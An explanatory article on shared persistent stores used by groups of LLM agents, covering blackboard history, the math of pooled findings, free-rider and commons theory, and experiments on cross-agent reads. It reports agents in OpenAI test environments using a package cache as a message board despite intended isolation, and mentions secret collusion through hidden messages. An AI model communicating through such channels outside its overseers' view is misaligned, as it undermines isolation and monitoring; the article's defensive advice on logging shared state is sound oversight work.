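# Shared persistent communication spaces among AI agents and what groups of agents can do with them

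## What a shared persistent communication space is

A shared persistent communication space is a store that several AI agents can write to and read from, and whose entries remain after the agent that wrote them has stopped. Examples include task boards, forums, wikis and folders of notes. A store that nobody set up for communication also counts if one agent can leave something in it and another can find it. Companies now run many agents side by side, and a shared store can let them work as a group, dividing up tasks and building on what earlier agents left. It can also spread mistakes, or plans that the people in charge never approved.

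### Agents, runs and what a run can remember

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text. An agent is an LLM that other software calls in a loop and equips with tools. The software sends the model a text, and the model returns an action, such as reading a file. The software then carries out the action, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) used a very simple version of this loop, in which each step is one call that returns one operation. At every step, the agent receives its instructions and the record of its own earlier operations and results, but never another agent's steps.

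A run is one agent's activity from the start of its task to the end. A company can start thousands of runs of one model at the same time. These runs have in common everything the model learned in training, but nothing that happens afterwards.

A model's context is the text it receives at each call, and its context window is the maximum length of that text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model itself normally does not change while it works, so whatever it learns about its task during a run exists only in the context. The next run starts from its instructions alone, without that text. A long run can also fill the window before it finishes, and then some of the text has to be removed.

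Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, measured what goes wrong at that point. They simulated an agent that organised up to 20 meetings at once, and after two rounds of replies they asked it to propose new times for one of them. With the whole history in context, about 11% of its proposals at the heaviest load repeated times that the invitees had already rejected. With a small memory that dropped the oldest replies first, 97% did. The memory limits were 1,500 tokens at most, so the result illustrates a mechanism but doesn't estimate how often working agents fail this way. At 20 meetings, keeping the whole history in context took 10.5 times as many tokens as giving the agent only the conversation it needed.

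A store outside the context eases both problems. An agent can save an intermediate result, let it drop out of the context, and fetch it when needed. The saved entry also outlasts the run. This property, called persistence, lets a later run begin where an earlier one stopped. If several agents share the store, they can read each other's notes. Persistence comes in degrees, though. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and Hauert gave groups of three agents a shared text store whose contents decay.

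### Messages and shared stores

To send a direct message, an agent has to know that the receiver exists. In Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google announced in April 2025 and handed to the Linux Foundation two months later, an agent publishes a description of its abilities, and another agent finds the description and sends a request. Once the receiver has dealt with a direct message, the message is normally of no use to anyone else.

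An agent can write to a shared store without knowing who will read the entry, when, or whether anyone will. The reader may be a run that starts after the entry is written. An entry written once can serve a thousand readers, but each reader has to look in the store, find the right entry and judge whether it still holds. An agent may not even know which entries are its own. In the store that Abrahamsson and colleagues built, a listing returned only the names of entries, and nothing distinguished an agent's own entries from those of others.

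Reading capacity is also scarce. Sreedhar and colleagues distinguish push, in which the sender decides when a message enters the recipient's context, from pull, in which messages wait outside the context until the recipient's own rules select them. In their model, an agent reads at most *b* messages per step and retains at most *C* tokens. If *n* agents each post *m* entries per step to a common board, the board gains *nm* entries per step, so no member can read everything once *n* exceeds *b/m*. How members choose what to read then matters a great deal. In simulated societies of 1,000 to 16,000 agents with heavy spam, agents that read messages in order of arrival missed every request, whereas reading messages with a refundable deposit first still found about 60% of the agents a request needed. These simulations used inboxes that each belonged to one agent, but the limit on reading also applies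 to a shared board.

Some products offer a board for this reason. Agent Rooms' *Tasks, lanes & the board*, documentation for a multi-agent tool, recommends that agents check the board for the state of the work because rereading the whole chat takes a lot of computation.

### Ancestors in computing and biology

Computer scientists developed the basic arrangement, called a blackboard system, long before language models. Independent programs read and write a common data area, and each contributes what it can to a problem that none could solve alone. The classic example is Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system whose best-known description dates from 1980. Separate modules handled sounds, syllables, words and phrases. Each module read hypotheses from the blackboard and posted new ones, so a good guess about a word could help another module identify an uncertain sound without either module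 having to call the other directly.

*An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) traces the tuple space back to Hearsay-II. The tuple space is a more formal version of the blackboard that David Gelernter and colleagues developed in the 1980s for Linda, a set of commands for coordinating programs. A tuple is a short ordered record, such as ("task", 17, "open"). A program can put a tuple into the space, read a copy of one or take one out. Programs request tuples by pattern instead of by address, so a request for any tuple that starts with "task" and ends with "open" returns one that matches. If none matches yet, the program can wait until one appears. Taking a tuple out removes it for every other program, so two workers cannot take the same task. A tuple can remain in the space long after the program that made it has stopped.

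The other source of the idea is stigmergy, a term from biology for coordination through traces left in a shared medium. Biologists first described it in termites building a nest. A termite drops a pellet of soil, the pellet prompts another termite to add to the same spot, and a pillar rises without any termite giving orders or having a plan of the whole. Computer scientists later modeled algorithms of this type on ants.

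For software agents, Abrahamsson and colleagues define the smallest stigmergic event as one agent reading an entry whose current value another agent wrote. Meeting this modest standard shows that information passed between the agents, but not that the writer intended it to or that the reader had any use for it. The two ancestors differ on intent, since an engineer designs a blackboard so that its users will cooperate, while termites cooperate without any design. Language-model agents can cooperate either way. Unlike either ancestor, they can also read a note written in ordinary prose, with no format fixed in advance, and act on the reasons in it.

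### Spaces for agents, spaces for people and incidental channels

Some spaces are designed for agents. For example, Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, launched Vercel Board in November 2026 as an experimental message board for agents. *Introducing Vercel Board* (2026) describes how it works. The board is divided into channels, which contain threads. An agent asks for the next open task of a certain type, such as a bug, and claims it. It posts progress reports in the task's thread, then records the result there, such as a link to the proposed code change. Another agent or a person can then review the work with its whole history in view.

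The claim is a lease that lapses unless the agent renews it. A lapsed task goes back into the queue, so an agent that crashes does not block the work permanently. An agent that tries to claim a task already under lease receives an error. Claiming a task is Linda's "take" operation with a time limit added. Le Fil IA's *Vercel lance un tableau expérimental pour coordonner les tâches* (2026), a machine-written news summary in French, reports that the lease lasts at most five minutes before renewal. Vercel's own example renews a claim for an hour, however, so the five-minute limit may apply only to the first claim.

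People can also take part. Vercel says in its release announcement that a board's owner controls access channel by channel, and that messages can pass between the board and workplace tools such as Slack. Le Fil IA reports a warning in the official documentation that the board's permissions do not carry over, so if a team connects a private Slack channel to an open channel on the board, every member of the Vercel team can read the private channel's messages. Vercel also reports that it rebuilt the automated coding operation for its product v0 on the board, and that this operation now merges more than half of the proposed code changes. The company gives no figure for the period before the rebuild, so the board's contribution is unknown.

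Other spaces began as tools for people. Edwards-Alexander, a technology executive at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a week in which ten engineers in Barcelona directed many coding agents to build a system for handling airline disruptions. All the agents worked in one code repository, the store in which programmers keep and merge their files. The engineers had told the agents to write plans, keep them in the repository and merge their work often. As a side effect, every agent could see the others' plans. When one agent marked a line of a plan as in progress, the others left that line alone. Once the work was complete, an agent whose task depended on it could go ahead, with notes on how the first agent had done it.

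The engineers noticed this and began to exploit it. They told an agent working on one component to watch the repository and integrate a related component when it arrived, which it did. The account is one participant's observation, without a comparison group, and Edwards-Alexander doubts that he could reliably reproduce the behaviour. However, a later change supports his explanation. The frequent merging overloaded the automated checks, so the engineers reduced it, and the agents lost their steady supply of news about each other's progress. He concludes that such a channel should exist separately from the code.

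An incidental channel is a shared space that its makers built for a purpose other than communication. A package cache, for example, stores copies of downloaded software so that machines don't have to download it again. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments used such a cache as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Agents could use shared scratch folders and memory services in the same way. A company that runs a task board expects communication on it and can set permissions and keep a log, but a company that runs a cache may never realize that agents can communicate through it. Abrahamsson and colleagues therefore advise treating any state that agents share as a communication channel, with separate areas for separate agents and a record of what each one does.

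### What makes a space machine-oriented

Agents can post on a site that looks like a human forum, such as Moltbook, a public forum for agents. A space becomes machine-oriented when its form suits agents better than people. Such spaces differ from human ones most obviously in pace and volume. In one trace that Abrahamsson and colleagues published, four agents find their shared data store empty, and about two minutes later two of them have each saved a partial result and read the other's. A person could follow that exchange, but not hundreds of them at once, around the clock, and keeping a log gives little oversight by itself if no one has time to read it.

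Agents also tend to label entries with short codes that are easy to look up but mean little to anyone who doesn't have the task in front of them. In the same trace, two agents with different number sequences each saved an answer under the name "eighth_term", and the second answer replaced the first. Agents' own names can be just as uninformative. According to Le Fil IA, an agent on Vercel Board posts under a profile it specifies but acts with the credentials of its operator or project, so the name on a post does not by itself establish who is behind it.

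Agents can also exchange encoded files, which a program can unpack easily but which look to a person like a string of random characters. Programs routinely store data this way, so encoding need not be an attempt to hide anything. Abrahamsson and colleagues contrast the OpenAI case, in which the agents communicated openly, with secret collusion, in which agents hide messages inside innocent-looking output. Whether a post contains an encoded file or a hidden message, a human overseer cannot understand it just by reading it.

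The biggest difference between human and agent forums may be their membership. People in a human forum have different histories, whereas every member of an agent forum may be a copy of the same model. Copies are likely to choose similar names and interpret a terse note in the same way, which makes it easier for them to work together without prior agreement. Hayler and colleagues, as summarised by Abrahamsson and colleagues, tested agents with partners they had not met before and found that leading models coordinated well with copies of themselves and poorly with other models. However, copies are also prone to make the same mistakes, and to accept each other's mistakes when they read them.

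### Collective capability

Collective capability is what a group achieves beyond the same number of isolated agents with the same total budget, measured as all the tokens or computing time the agents use. A group can outperform a single agent just by having more agents, so comparing the two would overstate collective capability. Suppose one agent solves a certain type of problem in 20% of attempts. If ten isolated agents try it and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.2)<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. A group of ten with a message board that solves 80% of such problems therefore does worse than ten isolated agents, even though its success rate is four times that of a single agent.

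The formula overestimates how well isolated agents perform. It assumes that somebody can recognise the correct solution among ten candidates, which is easy for a program with a good test and hard for a business plan. It also assumes that agents fail independently, but copies of one model often fail on the same problems. Experimenters therefore have to measure the isolated group's performance directly, using the connected group's method of choosing a final answer. They also have to count the tokens that agents use to read and write posts, or the connected group will have a larger budget.

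For some tasks, a larger computing budget does not help isolated agents. Abrahamsson and colleagues split a calculation between two agents so that each needed a number only the other had. Neither could work out the answer alone, however much computing it used. A task like this is a clean test of whether information gets through a shared space, but it does not measure how much the space would help agents that each already have all the information they need. For those agents, the benefit of communicating has to outweigh the computing it uses.

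## Theory of what a common record adds to a group

A common record can help a group even when each agent could in principle do the whole task alone. The agents can pool partial findings. For example, one works out how a file is laid out, another finds the right command, and a third reads both notes and finishes the job. They can also avoid repeating each other's failures. Suppose 100 methods look equally good, only one works, and each of 100 agents has time to try one. If they choose at random, the chance that at least one agent picks the right method is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. If they take turns and read which methods have already failed, one of them is certain to find it. But with a million methods, 100 agents would rarely choose the same one, so a list of failures would barely help. Copies of one model probably try the same methods first, so the list should help them more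 than it helps agents that choose at random.

Taking turns is slow. If the agents divide the labour instead, with each claiming a method before trying it, all 100 can work at once.

A record also lets later runs continue the work of earlier ones. If a task takes 1,000 steps and every run stops after 200, isolated runs will never finish it, but a handful of runs in sequence can if each leaves good notes for the next. Finally, an agent can run an experiment that helps others more than itself. For example, to learn whether a form accepts a second submission, an agent has to submit twice, which may spoil its own task. Agents that read the result can then avoid that risk.

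### A worked example of pooling

In a hypothetical example, a task needs three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 0.05 probability of making each one, independently of the other discoveries and the other agents.

| Arrangement | Formula | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.05<sup>3</sup> | 0.0125% |
| 100 isolated agents | 1 − (1 − 0.05<sup>3</sup>)<sup>100</sup> | about 1.2% |
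| 100 agents that pool finds | (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>)<sup>3</sup> | about 98% |
| 100 agents that pool finds and share blind spots | (0.8 × (1 − 0.9375<sup>100</sup>))<sup>3</sup> | about 51% |

A group of isolated agents succeeds only if a single agent makes all three finds. In a group that pools its finds, different agents can make them, and with 100 agents the chance that at least one makes any given find is over 99%. Matching the pooled group's 98% chance of success would take about 32,000 isolated agents. The calculation assumes that agents recognise their finds and that reading and combining the entries takes no time or effort.

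The last row drops the assumption that agents fail independently. Each find now has a 20% chance of being invisible to every copy of the model, perhaps because nothing like it appeared in training. To keep the average at 5%, each agent makes a visible find with probability 0.05/0.8, or 0.0625. Pooling then succeeds only about half the time, and adding copies would hardly help, because the success rate cannot exceed 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 51.2%, however many there are. The isolated group still succeeds about 1.2% of the time, so someone who tested only isolated agents would see almost no sign of the shared blind spots.

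Adding a different model helps more than adding copies. If 50 of the 100 agents run on a second model whose blind spots are independent of the first model's, pooling succeeds about 85% of the time. *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving* (2018) also treats diversity as desirable among agents that search for a solution together. But mixing models may make coordination harder, since tests by Hayler and colleagues suggest that models coordinate less well with other models than with their own copies.

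### Separating memory from cooperation

The worked example doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having several agents. One agent with a private notebook and 100 attempts at each find would also succeed about 98% of the time, because it too could keep every find. With a shared record, 100 agents can make those attempts at the same time, or 100 short runs can make them in sequence.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether sharing a blackboard speeds up a group of agents by more than the number of agents in it. In 1991 Clearwater, Huberman and Hogg reported that simulated agents that exchanged hints on a blackboard achieved a superlinear speedup, meaning that ten agents could be more than ten times as fast as one. Reia, Amado and Fontanari (2018), in *Agent-based models of collective intelligence*, found no such effect on the same type of problem. Their agents had to replace letters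 with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to assign the digits, and only one is right.

Each agent held a complete guess at which digit each letter stood for. At each step it either swapped two digits or adopted a hint from the board. A hint was a set of digits that made one column add up, such as D = 1 and T = 2 in the last column. Only six of the 351 possible hints belonged to the solution. Reia and colleagues counted the steps of all the agents together, so adding agents did not by itself lower the count. The board cut the total to about a tenth of what isolated agents without a board needed, but the saving was the same for one agent as for 100. Agents soon posted all 351 hints and then had nothing new to share. This implies that 100 isolated agents would have done about as well with private boards as with a shared one, because the board served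 as a memory that the agents otherwise lacked.

Cooperation helped more when Reia and colleagues limited the size of the board, so that agents had to erase old hints to post new ones. In the best case, this cut the work by another factor of ten. An agent that adopts a hint has to move up to six digits, which usually destroys any other hints in its guess. Correct hints are all compatible with one another, so they survived and were reposted more often. On a small board, they made up a larger share of what agents read. The best board size for 100 agents was 15 hints.

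Fontanari (2017), in *Reputation blackboard systems*, instead scored each hint by the quality of its poster's current guess, and agents chose high-scoring hints more often. This worked better than the plain board at every group size, but a single agent still needed the least total work. A hundred agents took about 13 times as many steps in total as one agent, though they would still have finished about eight times sooner. Fontanari suggests that some agents with nearly correct totals were stuck far from the solution, and that other agents were misled by their high scores.

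These simulated agents search blindly, and any of them could solve the puzzle alone given enough time. A language model can judge whether a hint makes sense, and a task may need more steps than one run allows, so groups of language models may gain more from sharing, but only experiments with them can show how much more. The simulations show that a fair test has to give isolated agents private notes, because otherwise the measured benefit of cooperation would include the benefit of memory.

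### Costs that grow with the group

If *N* agents each post *m* entries and every agent reads everything, the group reads *N*<sup>2</sup>*m* entries in total. With 100 agents, five entries each and 200 tokens per entry, each agent reads 100,000 tokens and the group reads 10 million. Doubling the group to 200 raises the total to 40 million but, in the worked example without shared blind spots, raises the chance of success by less than two percentage points. At some size, then, the extra reading caused by adding another agent outweighs the benefit, unless agents read selectively.

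Selective reading also causes errors. In meeting simulations by Sreedhar and colleagues, an agent with limited memory chose which conversations to keep. At the heaviest load, 58% of its proposals repeated meeting times that had already been rejected. That was much better than when the agent dropped the oldest replies, but far worse than when it kept everything.

A board can also create duplicate work. Agents that read the same list of open problems may all start on the one that looks most promising. In Fontanari's simulations, duplication noticeably increased the total work done by groups using the plain board once they had more than about 10,000 agents. Groups without a board could grow much larger before duplication had this effect, because their agents spread their search over the whole set of possible answers.

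The clarity of instructions also affects duplication. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated teams of language-model agents and found that they divided labour worst when their instructions were moderately ambiguous. The agents followed clear roles, and they sorted out the work themselves when roles were very vague. When the instructions only partly specified who should do what, the agents' own adjustments clashed with their assigned roles.

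The chance of conflicting writes grows faster than the group, because the number of pairs of agents rises roughly with the square of the group's size. If each agent saves a result under one of 1,000 equally likely names, the chance that at least two choose the same name is about 4% for ten agents and 55% for 40. Copies of one model choose some names more often than others, so they would clash more often. A store that keeps every version or blocks overwriting can prevent data loss, but readers then have to decide which version to trust.

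False entries do more damage when more agents read them and when each answer depends on more entries. If 2% of entries are false and an agent relies on three, all three are true about 94% of the time. If it relies on 30, all are true only about 55% of the time. The damage also depends heavily on how easily readers can check for errors. Almost all the hints on the unlimited puzzle board were wrong, but the board still helped because any agent could recognise the full solution at once.

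Agents that copy their group's best performer too often can do worse than agents working alone. In another version of the puzzle, Reia and colleagues let agents copy digits from whichever agent currently had the best score. Five agents that copied 96% of the time needed about a thirtieth of the work of isolated agents, but large groups that copied very often did worse than isolated agents. Once many agents held the same wrong answer with a good score, any agent that moved away from it soon returned to it by copying.

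### Who pays for a useful entry

An agent that writes a good entry, or checks an entry and marks it as false, helps all later readers but takes computing away from its own task. Let *c* be the value of what the contributor gives up, and *b* the benefit to each of *N* members, including the contributor. The contributor's net gain is *b* − *c*, and the group's is *Nb* − *c*. If *b* < *c* < *Nb*, the contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off.

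Suppose a note takes ten minutes to write and saves each of 100 agents, including the writer, one minute. The group gains 90 minutes, but the writer loses nine. If all 100 agents write such a note, each gains 90 minutes. But each could gain nine more by reading the others' notes and writing none, and if they all do this, there are no notes to read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* classifies this kind of problem as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

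The economist Mancur Olson made the problem central to social science with *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which he argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest without coercion or some separate reward. A member will provide a good alone if their share of the group's gain is larger than the cost *c* divided by that gain. With *N* equal members, each share is 1/*N* and the group's gain is *Nb*, so the condition reduces to *b* > *c*. Olson expected large groups to fail because each member's share shrinks. In his later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), he notes that a member gets a tenth of the benefit of acting in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million.

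This effect of size is weaker for written notes. A note that saves one reader a minute can save the next reader a minute too, so *b* need not fall as the group grows. A large group is also more likely to include someone for whom the note is worth writing. Oliver made a similar argument against Olson in *Paradox of Group Size*, that larger human groups have more resources and more people who might contribute them.

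Olson considered a good so inexpensive that a single member would pay for it, even if millions then enjoyed it, but he dismissed the case in a footnote as "empirically trivial". The case may be common for agents with a shared store, since an agent that saves a result for its own later use has already made the copy that others read. Olson also warned in the footnote that the provider stops at the amount that suits itself, however large the group becomes. An agent may likewise save a bare number and leave out the explanation that only other readers would need.

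Olson's remedy for large groups was the selective incentive, a reward or punishment that depends on whether a member has contributed. Labour unions, for example, often made membership a condition of employment. The owner of a board could give contributors priority or close the board to agents that never post. Owners of agents can also write the duty to contribute into every agent's instructions, an option that Olson's unions lacked.

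### Too many entries

Some entries benefit the agent that posts them and burden everyone else. The biologist Garrett Hardin described the general case in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), using the example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds but shares the loss from overgrazing with the other herdsmen. Each therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

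Readers' attention on a shared board is a common resource, like the pasture in Hardin's account of the commons. An agent that posts the same request ten times improves its own chance of an answer but gives every other agent more to read. Hardin treated pollution as the reverse case, in which people put something harmful into a commons instead of taking something out, and he included distracting advertising signs as an example. An unchecked claim on a board fits his description, because the effort of checking it would outweigh the poster's own share of the harm.

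Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as parking meters that make it expensive to occupy a space for long. A refundable deposit on messages works in a similar way. In a later text on Econlib, he wrote of the ruin of an "unmanaged commons", which is a narrower claim than the one in his first essay.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that the fate of a shared resource depends heavily on how it is managed. *Reformulating the Commons* (2000) observed that many communities had governed forests and fisheries successfully over long periods while others had failed, although standard theory predicted that people sharing a resource would always overuse it. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), described experiments in which participants who could talk, but had no way to enforce what they agreed, harvested less and earned more together than game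 theory predicted.

In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, Ostrom (2000) assumed that some people are rational egoists, some cooperate if others do, and some are willing to punish those who don't. In such a group, knowing how others have behaved helps cooperation to start. A persistent record could supply that knowledge, but only if readers can tell who wrote what. In an anonymous store such as the one Abrahamsson and colleagues built, an agent could not reward a contributor or avoid a cheat. Ostrom's evidence comes from people, and it is an open question whether a group of identical agents contains anything like her mix of types.

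### When the problem disappears

The dilemma arises only if members care more about their own results than about the group's. If all agents have the same aim, such as getting a shared program to work, each counts the full *Nb* as its own gain and contributes whenever *Nb* > *c*. Copies of one model can still face the dilemma if each aims to complete its own task, because their aims then differ even though their characters match.

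In a large group, even a weak concern for others can be enough to make an agent contribute. Suppose an agent gives each other member's benefit a weight *a*, where 1 means it matters as much as the agent's own. The agent contributes if *b* + *a*(*N* − 1)*b* > *c*. In the example of the ten-minute note, *a* has to exceed about 0.09 in a group of 100, but only about 0.009 in a group of 1,000, because the same note reaches more agents. Olson accepted that altruistic groups were logically possible, but he thought they had little practical importance among people with economic aims. That judgement may not apply to AI agents, because developers train language models to be helpful.

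The private cost *c* can also be close to zero, because an agent that has finished its task, or is certain to fail it, may have computing left and no other use for it. It also gains nothing from an entry that only later runs will read, because its own run will be over. A purely self-interested agent would then be indifferent to contributing, and any slight reason to help would be enough to make it contribute. Such an agent can also try an experiment that would be reckless for one with a good chance of success. Some agents at OpenAI did accept losses for the group in July 2026, although establishing their reasons requires separate evidence.

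### Conventions and focal points

Agents that want to cooperate still have to do it in compatible ways. If one saves its notes under "status" and another looks under "progress", the second won't find them, though either name would have worked if both had used it. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such problems in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an option a focal point, meaning one that stands out, so each person expects the other to choose it.

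Two agents that each pick a name at random from the same 100 have a 1% chance of matching. If each instead has a 90% chance of picking one particular name, they match at least 81% of the time. Copies of one model tend to pick the same names, which makes them overwrite each other's results but also helps them find each other's notes.

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how a solution of this kind can last. He defined a convention roughly as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it and prefer to do so if the others do, although a different regularity would have worked as well. In one of his examples, the telephone exchange in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes. A call could resume only if one person rang back while the other waited, so residents settled on a rule that the original caller rings back. A group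 of agents could settle who writes up a shared discovery in the same way, for instance by leaving it to whichever agent made it.

Lewis stressed precedent. People repeat what worked last time because they expect others to remember it too. Agents can find such precedents in a shared store. A new run that finds 50 entries in one format has good reason to use that format for its own entries. A convention can therefore outlast every agent that helped start it. It can also persist after it stops being useful. Even if every agent would prefer a different format, an agent that switches alone posts entries that the others may not find.

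## Experiments on whether agents use a shared store nobody mentions

An agent that follows a convention, or writes a note for the group, must at least suspect that others use the same store. The agents that used OpenAI's package cache as a message board had to discover for themselves that others were using it. That incident prompted Abrahamsson and colleagues, at Tampere University in Finland, to test under controlled conditions whether agents would use each other's results when nothing in their instructions revealed that other agents existed.

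### Two halves of one calculation

Each trial, which the researchers called a world, had four agents, all running the same model. Two were partners in a split calculation, and each could work out only its own half of what the final answer required. The other two had short arithmetic problems they could solve alone. Their entries kept a partner's result from being the only thing in the store.

The store held named entries. The instructions described it as "a persistent key/value store attached to this workspace", meant for saving intermediate results during long assignments. An agent had at most 20 steps, and at each one it could list the entry names, read an entry, write one or submit its final answer. The instructions also told it to keep working through obstacles and included a piece of advice that proved very important, to "check your workspace again before submitting".

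Abrahamsson and colleagues counted a cross-agent read, their minimal stigmergic event, when one agent read a value that another had written. They counted a joint success when both partners submitted the correct final answer.

### One world, step by step

In one world with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, agent 0 had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34. Agent 2 had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. The instructions called these results C_B and C_A and asked both agents for the product, 1326. Agents 1 and 3 each had to find the eighth term of a number sequence. The correct answers were 52 for agent 1 and 77 for agent 3.

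All four agents began by listing the store, which was empty, and then saved their own results. Agent 0 noted that nobody had supplied C_A and stored 34 under the name C_B, while agent 2 stored 39 under C_A. When agents 0 and 2 listed the store again, each saw the name of the value it lacked, read that value, listed the store once more and submitted 1326.

Agents 1 and 3 both stored their answers under the name "eighth_term", and only agent 3's answer, 77, survived. Agent 1 then read the entry, noted that it was incorrect and submitted 52. Under the researchers' measure, this is a cross-agent read, like the two reads between the partners, even though agent 1 had no use for agent 3's answer and came across it only because both had used the same name.

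A count of cross-agent reads can therefore make an accident look like cooperation. To check for this, Abrahamsson and colleagues also used a stricter count that excluded reads of any entry whose name the reader had also written to. In the original experiment, every world with a cross-agent read still had at least one under the stricter count, so the result did not change.

### Differences between models

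The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of them in 50 worlds each. A second researcher in the group rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol. The table shows how many worlds each event occurred in, out of all usable worlds. A world was unusable if, for example, the software could not interpret a partner's replies.

| Model | A partner wrote to the store | Cross-agent read | Joint success | Cross-agent read in the rebuilt version |
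|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50/50 | 50/50 | 48/50 | 50/50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48/50 | 50/50 | 34/50 | 1/1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40/40 | 40/40 | 30/40 | 50/50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49/49 | 45/49 | 15/49 | 42/50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34/49 | 26/49 | 12/49 | 7/28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30/96 | 6/96 | 1/96 | 4/47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9/50 | 2/50 | 0/50 | 4/50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1/50 | 0/50 | 0/50 | 0/50 |
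| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0/100 | 0/100 | 0/100 | 0/49 |

More advanced models did not consistently share more. GPT-5 nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, had cross-agent reads in almost every world, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Claude Haiku 4.5 shared far more than Claude Sonnet 5, a higher-tier Anthropic model.

The models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything to the store. In the original experiment, at least one agent listed the store's contents in 533 of the 534 usable worlds. But partners running Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved their halves, so the other partner had nothing to find.

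In 501 worlds across both versions of the experiment, a listing showed an agent an entry by another agent. In 493 of these worlds (98%), an agent then read another agent's entry. A world counted if any of its four agents did this, even if the value was irrelevant, so 98% is not the rate for individual agents. The figure also excludes models that never wrote, because their agents had no entries by others to read.

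### Signalling and listening

A cross-agent read shows that information reached an agent, but not that it changed what the agent did. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms "positive signalling" and "positive listening". Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it has observed or what it does. Positive listening means that a message changes what its receiver does.

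Lowe and colleagues found that agents can learn to send informative signals without learning to respond to them. They trained pairs of small neural networks to play games in which each player's reward depended on both players' moves. The players could send each other a symbol before they moved. After training, a player's symbol helped predict its own next move, which looked like communication. But changing the symbol had almost no effect on the receiver in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

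They then trained new pairs and replaced every symbol with a random one before it reached the other player. The original symbols still predicted their senders' moves about as well as before, although no other player ever saw them. This pattern arose because the same internal layers of each network produced both the move and the symbol. It almost disappeared when the researchers used separate networks for the two.

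Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend testing for listening by changing the message and seeing whether the receiver acts differently. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) applied this kind of test to language models, giving the receiver both its own evidence about a question and another model's message. Replacing a correct conclusion in the message with a wrong one lowered the receiver's accuracy in all 11 combinations of model and question set. Changing only the answer line and one sentence had a statistically significant effect in four of nine combinations.

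A better score after communication does not prove that the receiver used the message's content. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) studied agents that send each other their internal numerical states instead of text. For one small model, these messages raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 15 percentage points. Messages about a different problem still raised it by about eight points, so less than half of the gain came from information about the problem being solved. The Tampere tasks largely avoid this ambiguity, because an agent could not work out its partner's number through extra computation.

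### Changing the store and the instructions

Abrahamsson and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment, in both the original and the rebuilt version, to test whether agents used what the others wrote. In one condition, each agent had the same instructions and operations as before but could see only its own entries. GPT-6 Astra's joint success fell from 49 of 50 worlds to 0 in the original version and from 47 of 50 to 0 in the rebuilt one.

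This is better evidence than an earlier control that removed the store altogether, because removing it also changed the instructions and the available operations, either of which might affect an agent's behaviour. Making the stores private changed only who could see the entries. The agents kept looking for the missing value, and in the original version each used its private store an average of 6.2 times, compared with 5.0 times when the store was shared.

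Another condition kept the store shared but removed the advice to check the workspace again. For GPT-6 Astra, the number of worlds in which one agent read what the other had written fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions. Every partner still listed the store at the start, when it was empty. In the original version, 99 of 100 partners given the advice looked again after the other had written, and all 99 read the value they needed, while none looked again without the advice. Partners also wrote less often without it, in 28 of 50 worlds in the original version and 23 of 50 in the rebuilt one, compared with all 50 in each before.

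An instruction that most people would take for ordinary diligence thus determined whether the agents shared their results, but its effect varied by model. For GPT-5.4 mini, removing it cut the number of worlds with a cross-agent read from 33 to 11 of 50 in the original version, but had no clear effect in the rebuilt version. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely shared results, with or without the instruction. The main experiment always included it, so the high rates in the table might not hold without it.

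The researchers also tested whether models that rarely shared could use a partner's result if it was available. They put both halves in the store before the agents started. Claude Sonnet 5 achieved joint success in 48 of 50 worlds in the original version and all 50 in the rebuilt one, up from 0 and 1 when the store started empty. Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose partners had never written anything in the original main experiment, succeeded in all 100 worlds across the two versions.

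These models could therefore find and use the missing value. Abrahamsson and colleagues caution that filling the store in advance also removed the need to wait for the partner and look again, so a failure to write may not have been the only obstacle. They put in only correct values. A partner could not have checked a false one, because it lacked the number needed to calculate the other half. Agent 1 in the traced world could reject 77 because it could work out the correct answer itself.

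### Using a result and intending to communicate

Agents used each other's results in the private store, but an agent can leave something useful without meaning to communicate. *Stigmergic Cues and their Uses in Coordination* (Tummolini, Mirolli and Castelfranchi, 2009) distinguishes traces that only reveal what an agent has done from traces that an agent leaves as a message. In the paper's simulations, agents first search for resources alone, then adjust to traces of what others do, and finally act partly to inform others. An intermediate result that an agent saves for its own use is more like a trace that only reveals what the agent has done.

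GPT-6 Astra's partners wrote in all 50 worlds whether the store was shared or private. Equal rates like these are weak evidence against an intention to communicate. Abrahamsson and colleagues count them as evidence because agents that kept notes for themselves would write equally often in both conditions. But the instructions were identical, so an agent that hoped somebody would read its entry would also have written in both.

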